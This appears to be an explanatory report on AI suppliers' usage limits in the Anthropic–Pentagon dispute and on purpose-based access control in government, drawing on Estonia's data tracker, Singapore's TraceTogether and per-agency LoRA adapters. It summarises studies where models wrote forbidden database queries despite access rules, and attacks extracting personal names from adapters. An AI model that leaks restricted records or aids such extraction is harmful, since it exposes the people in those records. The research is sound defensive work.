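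| | Judge Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, on military procurement | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can be a risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may manipulate a product to deny its function |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
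| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld, by two votes to one |

Judge Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its speech, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. The Pentagon originally feared that Anthropic would disable or alter Claude during an operation. The government did not dispute evidence that Anthropic can't access, change or shut down a model after delivering it, and that the Pentagon tests each version before using it. The government then argued that a future version might be "poisoned". Lin pointed out that the exceptions had been in place for two years, during which the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance. The day after the designation, Michael had emailed Amodei to say that they were "very close" to a deal.

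Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the appeals court's majority, held that the 2018 law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The court reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the Pentagon can't keep using an old version forever. Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026) reports that the court also noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The majority agreed that the Constitution protects Anthropic's public advocacy, but found that the Pentagon had acted because of the refused contract term.

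Each of the two accounts of the government's motive convincingly explains part of what happened. Hegseth's ultimatum was about a contract term, which supports the appeals court's account. But a dispute over military terms doesn't explain an order to every agency. The order even covered the National Endowment for the Arts using Claude to design its website, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California observed in March.

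Neither court decided whether a supplier's limits bind the government after it signs a contract containing them. Neither lawsuit accused the Pentagon of breaking the exceptions, so no judge had to define "mass surveillance" or decide what Anthropic could claim for a breach. Lin's ruling protects a company that argues for limits in public, but she also confirmed that the Pentagon could choose any AI supplier it liked, so it may still refuse to buy from that company.

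The appeals ruling creates a problem for any supplier that wants to enforce its limits. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), written by a lawyer for a technology trade association that also supported Anthropic, quotes Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson's dissent. She objected that the majority treats a contractor as a risk if it is "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions" that the Pentagon finds unreasonable. Lin, by contrast, found the government's fears baseless partly because Anthropic had no way to interfere. If both rulings stand, a supplier may be excluded because it can enforce its limits, but without that ability it has to trust the customer to follow them.

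On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argues in its petition that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). On 20 November, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small basis for a prediction. As of the latest report, the court had not decided whether to rehear the case.

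For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work, while Lin's ruling stops civilian agencies from enforcing the president's ban. Relations with the rest of the government had already improved by April, and news reports cited in the ruling said that month that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, was using Anthropic's newer Mythos model.

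### What rival suppliers accepted

Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* reports that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the measures against Anthropic. OpenAI then published extracts from the agreement, which allow all lawful uses. It also describes mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons as red lines, but ties them to existing rules. The extracts bar its system from independently directing weapons only where law or Pentagon policy already requires human control. After criticism, OpenAI added a clause against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, which also refers to current law.

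The difference would matter most if the rules changed. OpenAI says its agreement holds the Pentagon to the rules in force when the two signed it. If a court disagreed, a new Pentagon policy on human control could loosen OpenAI's limit on weapons, whereas Anthropic's limit would have stayed the same.

However, OpenAI says it has more technical control than Anthropic had. It runs its models in the cloud with its own safety software, and some of its staff have security clearance to oversee the work. Amodei dismissed the arrangement as "safety theater" in an internal memo that later leaked. He was a competitor writing on the day Anthropic lost the Pentagon's business, and outsiders cannot check his claim while the work is classified.

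Two other suppliers, xAI and Google, have not published their terms in comparable detail. Elon Musk's xAI reportedly accepted the "any lawful use" terms without conditions, and Google's Gemini is also going onto classified networks.

### Replacing a supplier that refuses

Hegseth told Amodei in February that the Pentagon had many other suppliers and that none of them would have a veto over it. Michael said that by June the department had completed about two-thirds of its move away from Anthropic with little disruption, and that OpenAI and Gemini models were replacing Claude on classified networks. MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology, reported his account and a 29 September deadline for the armed forces and their contractors to remove all Anthropic software. It is unclear whether they met the deadline.

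Anthropic's contract limited the Pentagon's use of Claude but not its use of other companies' models. If Claude's terms forbid analysts from searching the location data of millions of Americans, the analysts can run the same search on a model whose terms don't. An open-weight model has no supplier that can refuse. A statute banning the search would apply whichever model the analysts used.

A supplier has more influence while its model is hard to replace. The Defense Production Act threat suggests that Claude was hard to replace, at least in February. In March, weeks after the president's ban, the armed forces were still using it in the war with Iran through Maven, Palantir's targeting system, according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon's punitive measures against 'supply chain risk' Anthropic* (2026). Maven helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.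 Neither exception in Anthropic's contract would have prevented this use if people approved each strike. Even at its strictest, the contract left the military a great deal of freedom, and Anthropic could influence the rest only until the Pentagon installed a replacement.

### Detecting a breach on a classified network

If the Pentagon had accepted the exceptions and then ignored them, Anthropic would probably not have known. It can't see the prompts, and the risk scores stay with the customer. Anything it hears is likely to come from people who work on the systems. The Pentagon complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. According to media reports that Anthropic gave the appeals court, the company had raised concerns with Palantir about Claude's role in the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January.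 Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to the use. The Pentagon still cited the question as a reason to distrust the company, which would discourage any supplier from asking similar questions.

A contract could provide for inspection instead. Claude Gov already scores prompts for risk, so cleared reviewers could read the highest-scoring ones on the classified network and report only the number of suspected breaches to the company. The reviewers could work for the supplier or for the Pentagon's inspector general, its internal watchdog. The Pentagon would more easily accept the inspector general's reviewers, because no company employee would see military secrets.

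Anthropic could also train Claude to refuse forbidden work, which would not require an inspector. The Pentagon would probably discover the refusals when it tested the model, so they would not be covert. Under the September ruling, however, it could still treat them as a reason to exclude the company.

Both methods have trouble with work that analysts divide into small steps. An analyst might ask Claude to match two tables by phone number, then sort the result by home address, then write a short profile of each household. Each request looks like clerical work, so it would get a low risk score, and a model trained to refuse mass surveillance would have no reason to refuse it. The surveillance is apparent only to someone who knows that the tables cover a whole city and that nobody in them is a suspect. To find it, a reviewer would need a record of which datasets each request used and what the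 analyst used them for.

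## Access controls that record purpose: Estonia and Singapore

Estonia logs who looked at records in many government databases and why, and it lets residents read some of the entries. In January 2021, people in Singapore learned that police could use Covid-19 contact-tracing data, despite the government's promise to use it only for contact tracing. Within a month, Parliament passed a law limiting police use of the data.

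### Checking the role and checking the reason

Most organisations control access by role. An administrator gives the role "caseworker" permission to read housing claims, and every caseworker gets it. This saves setting permissions one person at a time, but the software doesn't check why someone wants a file. A caseworker can open a former husband's claim to find his new address as easily as a colleague can open it to review his rent.

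Purpose-based access control also checks the reason the user declares. *Share No More Than the Request Requires* (2026) traces the idea to "Hippocratic" databases, which tag data with its allowed purposes when it is collected and filter every query against the tags. *Lawful and Accountable Personal Data Processing with GDPR-based Access and Usage Control* (2025) explains that Byun and colleagues (2005) arranged purposes in a hierarchy and authorised each user for particular ones.

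The software permits a request only if the user's role allows the declared purpose and that purpose matches, or falls under, a purpose for which the organisation may use the data. Some versions also list prohibited purposes, which override the allowed ones.

Suppose the housing ministry tags Ana's household record with the purpose "housing support", which covers "assessing a claim", "paying rent" and "checking for housing fraud". A caseworker who wants to know whether her brother's stay changes her benefit declares "assessing a claim". That falls under housing support, so the software opens the record. A detective looking for the brother declares "burglary investigation", which falls under "criminal investigation", so the software blocks access even though the detective and the suspect are real. If a judge then orders the ministry to release the address, an official can add the new purpose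 to that record only, for that case only, and the log will record who added it.

Access depends heavily on where officials place fraud in the hierarchy. A police fraud team permitted to declare "checking for housing fraud" would pass the check, and it would be looking for undeclared lodgers. Whoever draws up the hierarchy therefore decides which uses are compatible, a judgment European law requires under purpose limitation, and may do so on a settings page that nobody outside the ministry reads.

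The detective could also lie. Software can't verify the stated purpose, but it can require a case number and check that the case exists and concerns the person in the record. A false declaration then takes more effort and leaves evidence. India's NATGRID could not always apply this test, because officers can search before anyone has opened a case.

The check also can't control what happens after the data leaves the system. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026), which applies a similar check to AI systems that take actions, warns that approving a request doesn't prove that every later use of the data fits the purpose. When an agency copies a whole file out of the controlled system, as CMS did with its Medicaid records, the check no longer applies to the copy.

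### A request through an AI assistant

Suppose the ministry and the police use one assistant on a shared platform, and a caseworker asks it whether Ana has to declare her brother. The request could go through five steps:

1. **Identity.** The caseworker signs in with a staff card, and the platform looks up the caseworker's role.
2. **Purpose.** The caseworker opens Ana's case and selects "assessing a claim". A program outside the model applies the rule above.
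3. **Retrieval.** The search software looks only at records that pass the rule. It finds Ana's claim form and the guidance on visitors, and never searches the police files.
4. **Answer.** The model receives the question and those documents, and writes a reply.
5. **Log.** The platform records the caseworker, the time, the purpose, the case number and every record the search returned.

If the detective asks where the brother is staying, the search returns nothing from the housing register. Rewording the question won't get the address out of the model, because the model never received it. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) proposes this arrangement for clinics and personnel offices. It puts a "deterministic gate" between the model and the documents, which is an ordinary program that always gives the same answer to the same request. The paper also points out that a general law may not settle local questions,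 such as which nurse in a clinic may read a particular patient's file, so someone still has to write those rules.

It is harder to limit access by purpose in conversations than in forms. When Ana asked about her benefit, she mentioned her brother's release from prison in the same message. The ministry can tag the message for housing support, but a caseworker who reads it to answer her question will also read about her brother. Fine-tuning needs separate limits, because the gate has no effect on what the model learned from claims.

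### Can the model apply the rules itself?

A ministry could leave out the gate and tell the model who is asking and what they may see. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (Klisura, Khoury and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language models follow such instructions. The tests covered roles rather than purposes, but a model that can't apply a rule about roles is unlikely to do better with a rule that also depends on purpose.

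The researchers took two public collections of questions about databases, Spider and BIRD, and created four roles for each database. One role could see everything, another only some of the tables, and a third all the tables but only some of the columns. The fourth could see little except a few harmless tables. For each of about 55,000 combinations of question and role, a rule-checking program determined whether the role permitted an answer. The models then had to write a database query to answer the question, or refuse.

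The researchers compared three designs. In the first, one model read the rules and the question and handled the whole task. In the second, one model wrote the query and another checked it against the rules. In the third, they fine-tuned a model on examples of permitted and refused requests so that it would learn to follow permissions without a separate check.

They scored refusals from 0 to 1, penalizing both allowing a forbidden request and refusing a legitimate one. Adding the second model usually helped. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini rose from 0.80 to 0.88 on Spider and from 0.70 to 0.85 on BIRD, and the much weaker Mistral 7B rose from 0.60 to 0.87 and from 0.55 to 0.82. The paper describes the gain as consistent, but when the prompt included worked examples, GPT-4o-mini did better alone than with a checker on both collections.

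A fine-tuned Mistral 7B achieved the best single result, 0.93 on Spider. But it had trained only on Spider's databases, and it scored 0.66 on BIRD. A ministry that relied on fine-tuning might see a similar drop whenever it connected a new register.

The researchers also sorted BIRD's rules by length and measured how often each design let through a request that it should have refused:

| Design | Short rules | Medium rules | Long rules |
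|---|---|---|---|
| One model with instructions (GPT-4o-mini) | 12.8% | 22.8% | 19.2% |
| A second model checks (GPT-4o-mini) | 5.5% | 17.3% | 33.0% |
| Fine-tuned model (Mistral 7B) | 8.0% | 20.0% | 40.0% |

The long rules averaged about 23,000 characters, or perhaps eight printed pages. A whole government's rules on sharing data would be far longer. The checking model, the safest choice for short rules, let through a third of the forbidden requests when the rules were long.

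Smaller models sometimes began with "Access Denied" and then wrote the forbidden query. In large databases, models invented columns or confused similar ones, such as a user's revenue and a customer's income, so the query no longer matched the rule. Models also misapplied detailed permissions. In one example, a user could see the names of employees and departments but not salaries. When asked for average salaries, the single model wrote the query, while the checking model detected the salary column and refused.

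All the models in the study are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones would probably leak less. Klisura and colleagues also tested clear rules and single questions. Real permissions overlap and conflict, and users can rephrase a question until it works.

But even with a better model, the main reason to put the check elsewhere would remain. The researchers could score the answers only because an ordinary program had already applied every rule. A ministry with rules that precise can run the same kind of program before retrieval and use the model to understand the question and write the reply. The second design does not do this, since its checker was itself a language model. Where a rule is too vague for a program, a model could suggest an interpretation, but an official should decide.

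### How Estonia exchanges records

Estonia has no central database of everyone's records. Each agency keeps its own database and queries the others through X-Road, a system the state introduced in 2001. Each organisation connects through its own server, which signs and encrypts the messages it sends, so an agency can't easily deny a query later. A witness told Canada's parliament that the state sets security standards for joining and that X-Road logs and time-stamps every exchange (openparliament.ca).

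The same witness said that agencies use electronic services that return predefined data instead of searching one another's databases directly. A housing register could offer one service that confirms whether someone receives benefit and another that lists the household, and allow the police to use only the first. This lets the register's owner decide in advance what each organisation can ask, although it doesn't check the purpose of each request.

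The traffic register has separate services for the police, which cover people, vehicles and driving rights. *About 129,000 police queries per day*, by the IT company Nortal, gives the average for December 2025 to May 2026, which is roughly one query a day for every ten residents of Estonia. Nortal also found that about two-thirds of all X-Road requests went from one government body to another. No supervisor could read so many queries, so Estonia also relies on people to check the queries made about their own records.

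Since 2017, residents have been able to use the data tracker on Estonia's state portal to see which officials and agencies looked at their records. Plantera's *With the data tracker, visibility prevents misuse* reports that it also shows the time and purpose of each lookup. According to the Information System Authority's *Data tracker* page, each database owner must build a service that supplies these entries. This helps explain why the tracker, which is voluntary, covered only 22 databases by November 2026.

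Maarja Kirss of Estonia's Data Protection Inspectorate told Plantera that the tracker prevents misuse because officials know that people can check. Her example is a doctor who reads the records of a neighbour who isn't a patient. The fine is typically no more than €100. That may stop a curious doctor, who also risks an embarrassing conversation with the neighbour, but it would hardly deter someone offered money for an address.

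The tracker has also exposed a problem caused by automated systems rather than individual officials. Estonia's public broadcaster reported in *State systems illegally passing around personal data on massive scale* (ERR News) that many institutions' systems were automatically sending broader queries than the law allowed. The logs had recorded these queries, but people recognized the problem only when they saw entries for doctors they had not visited in some time.

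### What the tracker hides

Police and intelligence searches are the hardest to show to the people searched, because a suspect who sees that detectives have looked at a bank account can empty it. *Täitemenetluse seadustiku ning tsiviilkohtumenetluse seadustiku ja täitemenetluse seadustiku rakendamise seaduse muutmise seadus*, Logussov and Uustalu's explanatory memorandum to a 2025 bill on bank queries, sets out two kinds of exception. Security agencies need not connect to the tracker when carrying out their statutory security duties or vetting people for clearance, partly because their methods are state secrets. In criminal cases, the investigating body may delay showing a query, show only part of it or withhold it.

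A broader bill, which the Estonian government approved on 26 November 2026, would extend the tracker to about 300 databases, including those that the police and the Internal Security Service use. The justice and digital affairs minister, Liisa Pakosta, says people will hear about surveillance only after the proceedings end (Daily Baltic, *Estonia moves to expand data tracker to 300 databases*, 2026). *When Police Searches Stay Hidden* (Teige, 2026) reports that authorities could also temporarily withhold entries to protect national security.

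Delaying an entry is a reasonable compromise because the person can still complain later, and officers who know this have a reason to behave. A complete exemption removes that check and leaves only internal supervisors and outside watchdogs. The tracker therefore offers the least protection against officials whose searches could do the most harm.

### Bank statements and an ambulance record

The tracker missed one of Estonia's most serious cases. Public bodies and bailiffs use the enforcement register to send banks questions and orders to seize money. The Financial Intelligence Unit, which investigates money laundering, used it to obtain people's bank statements without an adequate legal basis. LHV, an Estonian bank, is claiming €247 million in damages and says the unit did this to its customers 1,289 times between January 2020 and July 2025, according to Baltic News' *LHV demanding damages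 of €247 million from FIU over banking data access*.

Customers could not see these queries. The register only passes messages between agencies and banks, and nobody was required to connect it to the tracker. According to the memorandum, an agency must record each query's purpose, case reference and legal basis, but it keeps these records in its own system, where the register's operators can't see them. An agency under suspicion therefore held the evidence itself, even when its records were complete.

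The office of Chancellor of Justice Ülle Madise, who checks whether the state respects the constitution, uncovered the practice. In her letter to the minister, *Täitmisregister ja andmejälgija*, Madise (2025) argued that the tracker should show as many queries as possible and that any exception needs a clear basis in law. She added that the register's regulations could not replace a statute allowing agencies to obtain bank statements in administrative proceedings. A purpose check would not have solved this problem, because fighting money laundering was a genuine purpose, but Parliament had not clearly decided that it justified reading the statements.

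Pakosta suspended the unit's access in summer 2025. The unit's head, Matis Mäeker, said that if fraudsters stole €700,000 from a Finnish artists' association and sent it to an Estonian account, his staff could not tell Finland where the money had gone (Daily Baltic, *Money Laundering Data Bureau seeks powers back from parliament*, 2026). In late October 2026 Parliament approved rules on when the unit may request bank data. The finance minister, Jürgen Ligi, called the interruption of more than a year disproportionate (Daily Baltic, *Parliament approves rules for financial intelligence unit to regain bank-data access*, 2026). His complaint about the delay is fair, but the remedy was a clear law, which Parliament could have passed sooner.

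Estonia also made the tracker compulsory for bodies that send bank queries through the register. The tax authority and the bailiffs met the deadline of 1 October 2026, but the police and the Internal Security Service did not finish the software in time. Three weeks later the ministry ordered the register's operator to suspend their access (Daily Baltic's *Estonia suspends police agencies’ access to enforcement register* (2026)). The head of the security service, Margo Palloson, objected that the law exempts its security work and asked for that access back (Daily Baltic's *Kapo seeks restored access to enforcement register* (2026)). He seems to have a good case based on the wording of the exemption.

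The government enforced its rules seriously when it disconnected its own police for missing a transparency deadline. It could cut off their access only because the banks still held the data and the agencies had to request it each time, whereas ICE had its own copies of the Medicaid file.

Even when agencies request one record at a time, the person who answers may release too much. In September 2025, an Estonian police officer reviewing a gun licence after an incident involving drug intoxication asked for an ambulance crew's notes. *Estonia's Patient Privacy Breach* (Teige, 2026) reports that the state's health data centre supplied them and admitted in November 2026 that it had lacked a sufficient legal basis. The police had reviewed their own access to sensitive information and missed the case.

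On 20 November the Data Protection Inspectorate formally warned the police. According to *Watchdog Warns Police Over Patient Records* (Teige, 2026), officers must now establish what they need, which law lets them ask for it, and whether a narrower question would do. The police had good reason to worry about an intoxicated gun owner, but they could have addressed the danger by asking a doctor whether the owner was fit to keep a gun, without seeing everything the crew wrote down.

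### TraceTogether and the police in Singapore

Singapore launched TraceTogether in March 2020 to find people who had been near someone with Covid-19. Phones running the app, and later small tokens for people without a phone, exchanged temporary codes over Bluetooth when they were close together. Each device stored the codes it received for 25 days, and users uploaded them only when health officials needed to trace their contacts. The government's server held users' contact details but no running record of who had met whom.

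In June 2020 Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister in charge of digital government, said officials would use the data only for contact tracing. On 4 January 2021 Desmond Tan, a minister of state for home affairs, told Parliament that the police could also obtain it for criminal investigations under the Criminal Procedure Code (CPC). They had already done so in a murder case from May 2020. Balakrishnan admitted that he "had not thought of the CPC" when he made his promise, according to Mothership (2021). Four days after Tan's statement, in the information ministry's *Upcoming Legislative Provisions For Usage Of Data From Digital Contact Tracing Solutions* (MDDI, 2021), the government acknowledged its error.

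Police could demand TraceTogether data under a general law older than the app. The government had launched the app without exempting it from that law, so nobody had quietly extended it to policing. Pritam Singh, the leader of the opposition, found it unfathomable that an efficient government had overlooked this, though he saw no dishonesty or malice.

The app's design still protected people to some extent, because without a central record of encounters the police could not search the whole population's meetings. But officers could still use legal orders to demand the codes stored on people's phones, one person at a time.

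Parliament passed a law on 2 February under an urgent procedure. It bars police and other law enforcement agencies from using the Criminal Procedure Code "or other written law" to obtain personal contact-tracing data, except in cases involving one of seven categories of serious offence. Smart Nation Singapore, the government's digital programme, lists these as murder and other crimes that seriously hurt or kill the victim; kidnapping; serious sexual offences; drug trafficking that carries the death penalty; terrorism; offences involving dangerous weapons; and escape from custody by someone likely to cause imminent harm. An ordinary burglary is not on the list, so the police could not have used the data to find Ana's brother.

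An official who breaks the rules faces a fine of up to S$20,000, up to two years in prison, or both, according to the South China Morning Post's *Coronavirus*. That is a much stronger deterrent than €100. Ministers would have to return to Parliament to expand the list, according to another version of the report.

Much of the protection comes from the words "or other written law". Singapore's Parliament used them to override the general power explicitly, so officers could not use another act to get the same data, whereas ICE could use the 1952 immigration statute in the Medicaid case. A software setting could not have given people that protection, because an agency has to obey a lawful order whatever purpose its database allows.

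Tan defended police access by arguing that investigators must act quickly, and he gave Parliament an example for each category. He asked whether members would really tell officers racing to stop an attack not to use the data. Few would, but the same reasoning could justify access to almost any register, so the list of categories had to be short and difficult to extend.

It is hard to tell how much the disclosure reduced trust in the government. Bloomberg News' *Singapore Passes Law to Use Covid Tracing for Criminal Probes* (2021) described the controversy as unusual for Singapore. More than 70% of people were using the app or token by 21 December 2020, two weeks before the disclosure, but that figure doesn't measure trust because people had been told that using one would soon be compulsory in public places, as MustShareNews' *SNDGO Acknowledges Error In Not Stating That Police Can Access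 Data* noted. Someone who distrusted the police might still have carried a token to get into a shop. To measure the effect, researchers would need answers to the same questions about trust from before and after 4 January.

Tham (2021) reported in *Police will access TraceTogether data to help investigate only very serious crimes* that the government also promised to end the programme when the pandemic ended. The government shut TraceTogether down in February 2023 and announced that it had deleted the identifiable data, except for data from the 2020 murder case. A government can never delete its whole benefits register, so limits on the register's use have to last as long as the register does.

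## Fine-tuning a shared model separately for each purpose

Singapore could delete its contact-tracing data, and Estonia could cut off the police's bank queries, because the operators of both systems knew where the data was. Information that a shared model learns in fine-tuning is harder to control because it is spread through the weights, and checks on retrieval don't cover it. Engineers can avoid this by leaving the shared model unchanged and training a separate adapter on each agency's data. The software then attaches the benefits adapter for caseworkers and the police adapter for detectives.

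### How an adapter works

Most of a language model's computation consists of multiplying lists of numbers by large grids of weights, called matrices. Ordinary fine-tuning can change every weight in every matrix. Hu, Shen and colleagues' *LoRA* (2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, in which developers keep each original matrix W fixed and train only two thin matrices, B and A. The adapted model uses the weights W + BA.

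Suppose a matrix W turns a list of 4,096 numbers into another list of the same length. The adapter's first matrix, A, shrinks the incoming list to a much shorter one, say 8 numbers, and its second, B, expands those 8 back to 4,096. The model adds the result to W's output. The length of the short list is the adapter's rank. At rank 8, the adapter can change the output in only eight independent directions. Hu and colleagues suspected that adapting a model to one task needs few directions, and in their tests small adapters did about as well as full fine-tuning. B starts as all zeros, so before training the adapted model behaves exactly like the original.

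Adapters take up much less storage than full copies of a model. A square matrix of width 4,096 has 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 weights. At rank 8, a value that *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) uses, A and B together have 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 weights, 256 times fewer. Developers save more if they adapt only some of the matrices. For OpenAI's GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues' adapter took up about 35 megabytes, compared with 350 gigabytes for the full model. A hundred fully fine-tuned copies of GPT-3 would take up 35 terabytes, and one copy with a hundred adapters about 354 gigabytes.

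### A benefits adapter and a police adapter

Suppose a housing ministry trained a benefits adapter on its 40,000 past claims, and the police trained their own on old case reports. A caseworker's question would go to the base model plus the benefits adapter, and a detective's to the same base model plus the police adapter. Because the base weights never change, a benefits claim would have no effect on the answers the detective gets.

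*Permissioned LLMs* (Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a definition, under which access control works if the model produces every answer using only its general weights and weights trained on data the user may see. The paper proves that its designs meet the definition, provided the surrounding system identifies users correctly and users can't alter their own permissions. This is a much firmer basis than instructing one model to follow access rules, which often failed in Klisura and colleagues' tests.

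The proof depends on software attaching the right adapter. An engineer can add an adapter to the base weights and subtract it later, which suits a server that handles one agency at a time. A server that answers caseworkers and detectives at the same time has to keep the adapters separate and choose one for each request, so a software fault could give a caseworker the police adapter.

The base model also has to stay free of agency data. China's guidelines encourage departments to pool data and use feedback from the public to improve their models. If a government did this by retraining the base model on everyone's conversations, Ana's messages would affect the detective's model no matter which adapter the software attached.

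### How much a model loses without the right adapter

Fleshman, Khan and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University ran an early test of adapters as a form of access control in *AdapterSwap* (2024). They took pages from 21 websites, including Booking.com, the Daily Mail and a scientific publisher, and treated each site as a separate access class. For each of four base models with about 7 billion weights each, they trained one adapter per site. Then they gave a model the first half of a page and measured how well it predicted the second half, with and without that site's adapter.

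They measured perplexity. If a model gives each token (a word or part of a word) that actually comes next a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. When the probabilities vary, perplexity is the inverse of their geometric mean. A perfect predictor would score 1, and higher scores are worse.

| Base model | Perplexity with the permitted adapter | Perplexity without it |
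|---|---|---|
| Falcon | 4.2 | 16.1 |
| Gemma | 3.1 | 68.0 |
| Llama-2 | 2.4 | 15.2 |
| Mistral | 1.9 | 28.2 |

These figures mean that Llama-2 gave the correct next token a typical probability of about 42% with the adapter and 7% without it. Removing the adapter removed most of what the model had learned about the site.

The gap probably overstates the protection. In the "without" condition, the software used the best of the other 20 adapters rather than the base model alone, and a badly matched adapter can make predictions worse. The sites were also public, so the base models may have been trained on some of them. And because perplexity is averaged over a whole page, a locked-out model could predict most of a police report badly and still get one suspect's name right.

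The low scores with the adapter are worrying for a different reason. The adapters had trained on these pages, and they typically gave each token a probability of 42%, which suggests that they had memorised much of the text. A ministry's benefits adapter could likewise hold passages from real claims, and anyone who obtained the adapter could try to extract them.

### Trying to get names out of a locked adapter

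In *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing*, Shaaban and Elmahallawy (2026) directly attacked adapters they had trained on judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, emails from the bankrupt energy company Enron and Yelp reviews. A user unlocks an adapter by putting a secret key at the start of the prompt. Without a valid key, the software attaches an adapter trained on text in which a program had masked the personal details.

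In one attack, the researchers hid a person's name in a document, gave the model 50 possible names, and guessed the one to which it assigned the highest probability. Random guessing would succeed 2% of the time. On the court judgments, the attack on a model with 8 billion weights succeeded 53% of the time with the right key and 7.5% without it. On a much smaller model, it succeeded 29% of the time with the key and 12% without. The remaining success without a key may come from context, since some names are more likely in a case about a particular country.

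In another attack, they simply asked the small model questions and collected the personal details in its answers. They recovered about 7% of the details in the court files with the key and 0.2% without it.

The most relevant test for a government used three adapters and three keys on the small model. An attacker with the key for the Yelp reviews picked the right name in the court cases 8% of the time, no better than an attacker with no key. Similarly, a caseworker with the benefits adapter would presumably learn no more about police files than someone with no key.

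The attacker also couldn't word a prompt to make the system use another adapter. The program that chooses the adapter reads only the first token of the prompt, where the key goes, so nothing a user types afterwards can affect the choice. The program chose correctly in every test. However, a stolen key works until the organisation replaces it, and an authorised user, such as the caseworker looking for a former husband's address, would have a valid key. Shaaban and Elmahallawy leave misuse by authorised users out of their study because software can't distinguish it from legitimate use.

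### Choosing an adapter and deleting a record

An assistant with 21 adapters needs a way to select the one that suits each question. Fleshman and colleagues used a separate program that turns the question into a list of numbers, compares it with a statistical profile of each class, and picks the closest match among the adapters the user is allowed to use. The program picked the correct adapter 69% to 81% of the time, depending on the base model.

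The team fitted those profiles on samples from every class. In a government, whoever built the program would need samples of both housing claims and police files, and the program would hold a summary of each. The summaries would reveal little about any one person, but a shared component would have processed both agencies' data in a system meant to keep that data separate. A government can avoid this by choosing the adapter from the user's login and declared purpose. The login already shows that a caseworker works for the housing ministry, so the system doesn't need to compare the caseworker's question with police files.

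Deletion is simpler with separate adapters than with one fine-tuned model. Each document affects only one adapter, so removing it means retraining only that adapter. Fleshman and colleagues report that this takes up to 80 times less computing time than retraining on the whole dataset. In their tests, each adapter had less than 0.1% as many weights as the base model. After they removed pages and retrained, Llama-2's perplexity on those pages rose from 1.8 to 11.9.

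If a court ruled that the police had unlawfully trained their adapter on logs from the benefits assistant, the police could retrain it without the logs and without changing anyone else's model. They would also have to destroy every copy of the old adapter, which may be harder. ICE struggled to find all the copies of one Medicaid file, and an adapter is also a file that staff can copy and rename.

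A ministry that keeps personal records out of fine-tuning avoids the problem, since it can delete a record from a register without retraining anything. Fleshman and colleagues object that a model can read only a limited amount of retrieved text at once, whereas they trained their adapters on an average of more than 50 million tokens each. That limit matters for a question about a whole body of case law, but Ana's file is a few pages long and would fit easily. It makes sense to use adapters for general skills, such as writing a clear decision letter, and retrieval for facts about people.

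### Officials who need two adapters

Some officials legitimately work across the boundary, such as a joint team of benefit investigators and police officers. Jayaraman and colleagues tested three ways to serve people with access to several classes of data. Running several adapters at once and averaging their effects failed badly with more than two adapters. Merging the adapters' weights into one worked better, but quality fell as the number of adapters grew. Training a new adapter on the combined data worked best but took the most computation, because each combination of data needs its own adapter. A government with ten departments has 1,023 possible combinations, though few would ever be needed.

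Training a joint adapter is more expensive than merging two existing ones, but it has an advantage for a government. Someone has to bring the two datasets together, which needs a legal basis and leaves a record of the decision. Merging requires only the two adapter files. If the police obtained the benefits adapter and merged it with their own, they would gain some of what it had learned from claimants' data without receiving any claims. A rule about sharing records might not cover this.

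Merging also seems to have erased nearly everything the adapters had learned on one of the base models tested in *PermDoRA* (Sivaramakrishnan, Kombaiah Seetha and colleagues, 2026). Single adapters for three subjects raised the share of correct answers to short factual questions from about 0.7% to 12.4%. Merged adapters got about 0.5% right, although the tests used different combinations of subjects. The researchers tried to improve merging by averaging the direction of each adapter's changes separately from their size, but this made no consistent difference.

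Merging the adapters did not hide which subjects they had trained on. Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues scored how strongly the model's word probabilities suggested that a question came from an adapter's own subject. They reported the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a question from the subject scores higher than one from outside it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Merged adapters scored about 0.61, and single adapters averaged 0.65. The researchers conclude that their framework should not count as "strict isolation", and that systems needing strong guarantees still need formal privacy protection during training.

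Their caution is reasonable, but the figure is weaker evidence of leaks than it may seem. Jayaraman and colleagues, who devised the index, treat a high score as good because it shows that an adapter has learned its own subject and the others haven't. The score measures the trace that training leaves in a model someone is already allowed to use, so it doesn't show that a caseworker without the police adapter can learn anything from police files. Calculating it also requires the probability of each word, which a chat window doesn't normally show. The risk is greater for a merged adapter that several agencies can query, because people outside the police would then be using a model trained partly on police material.

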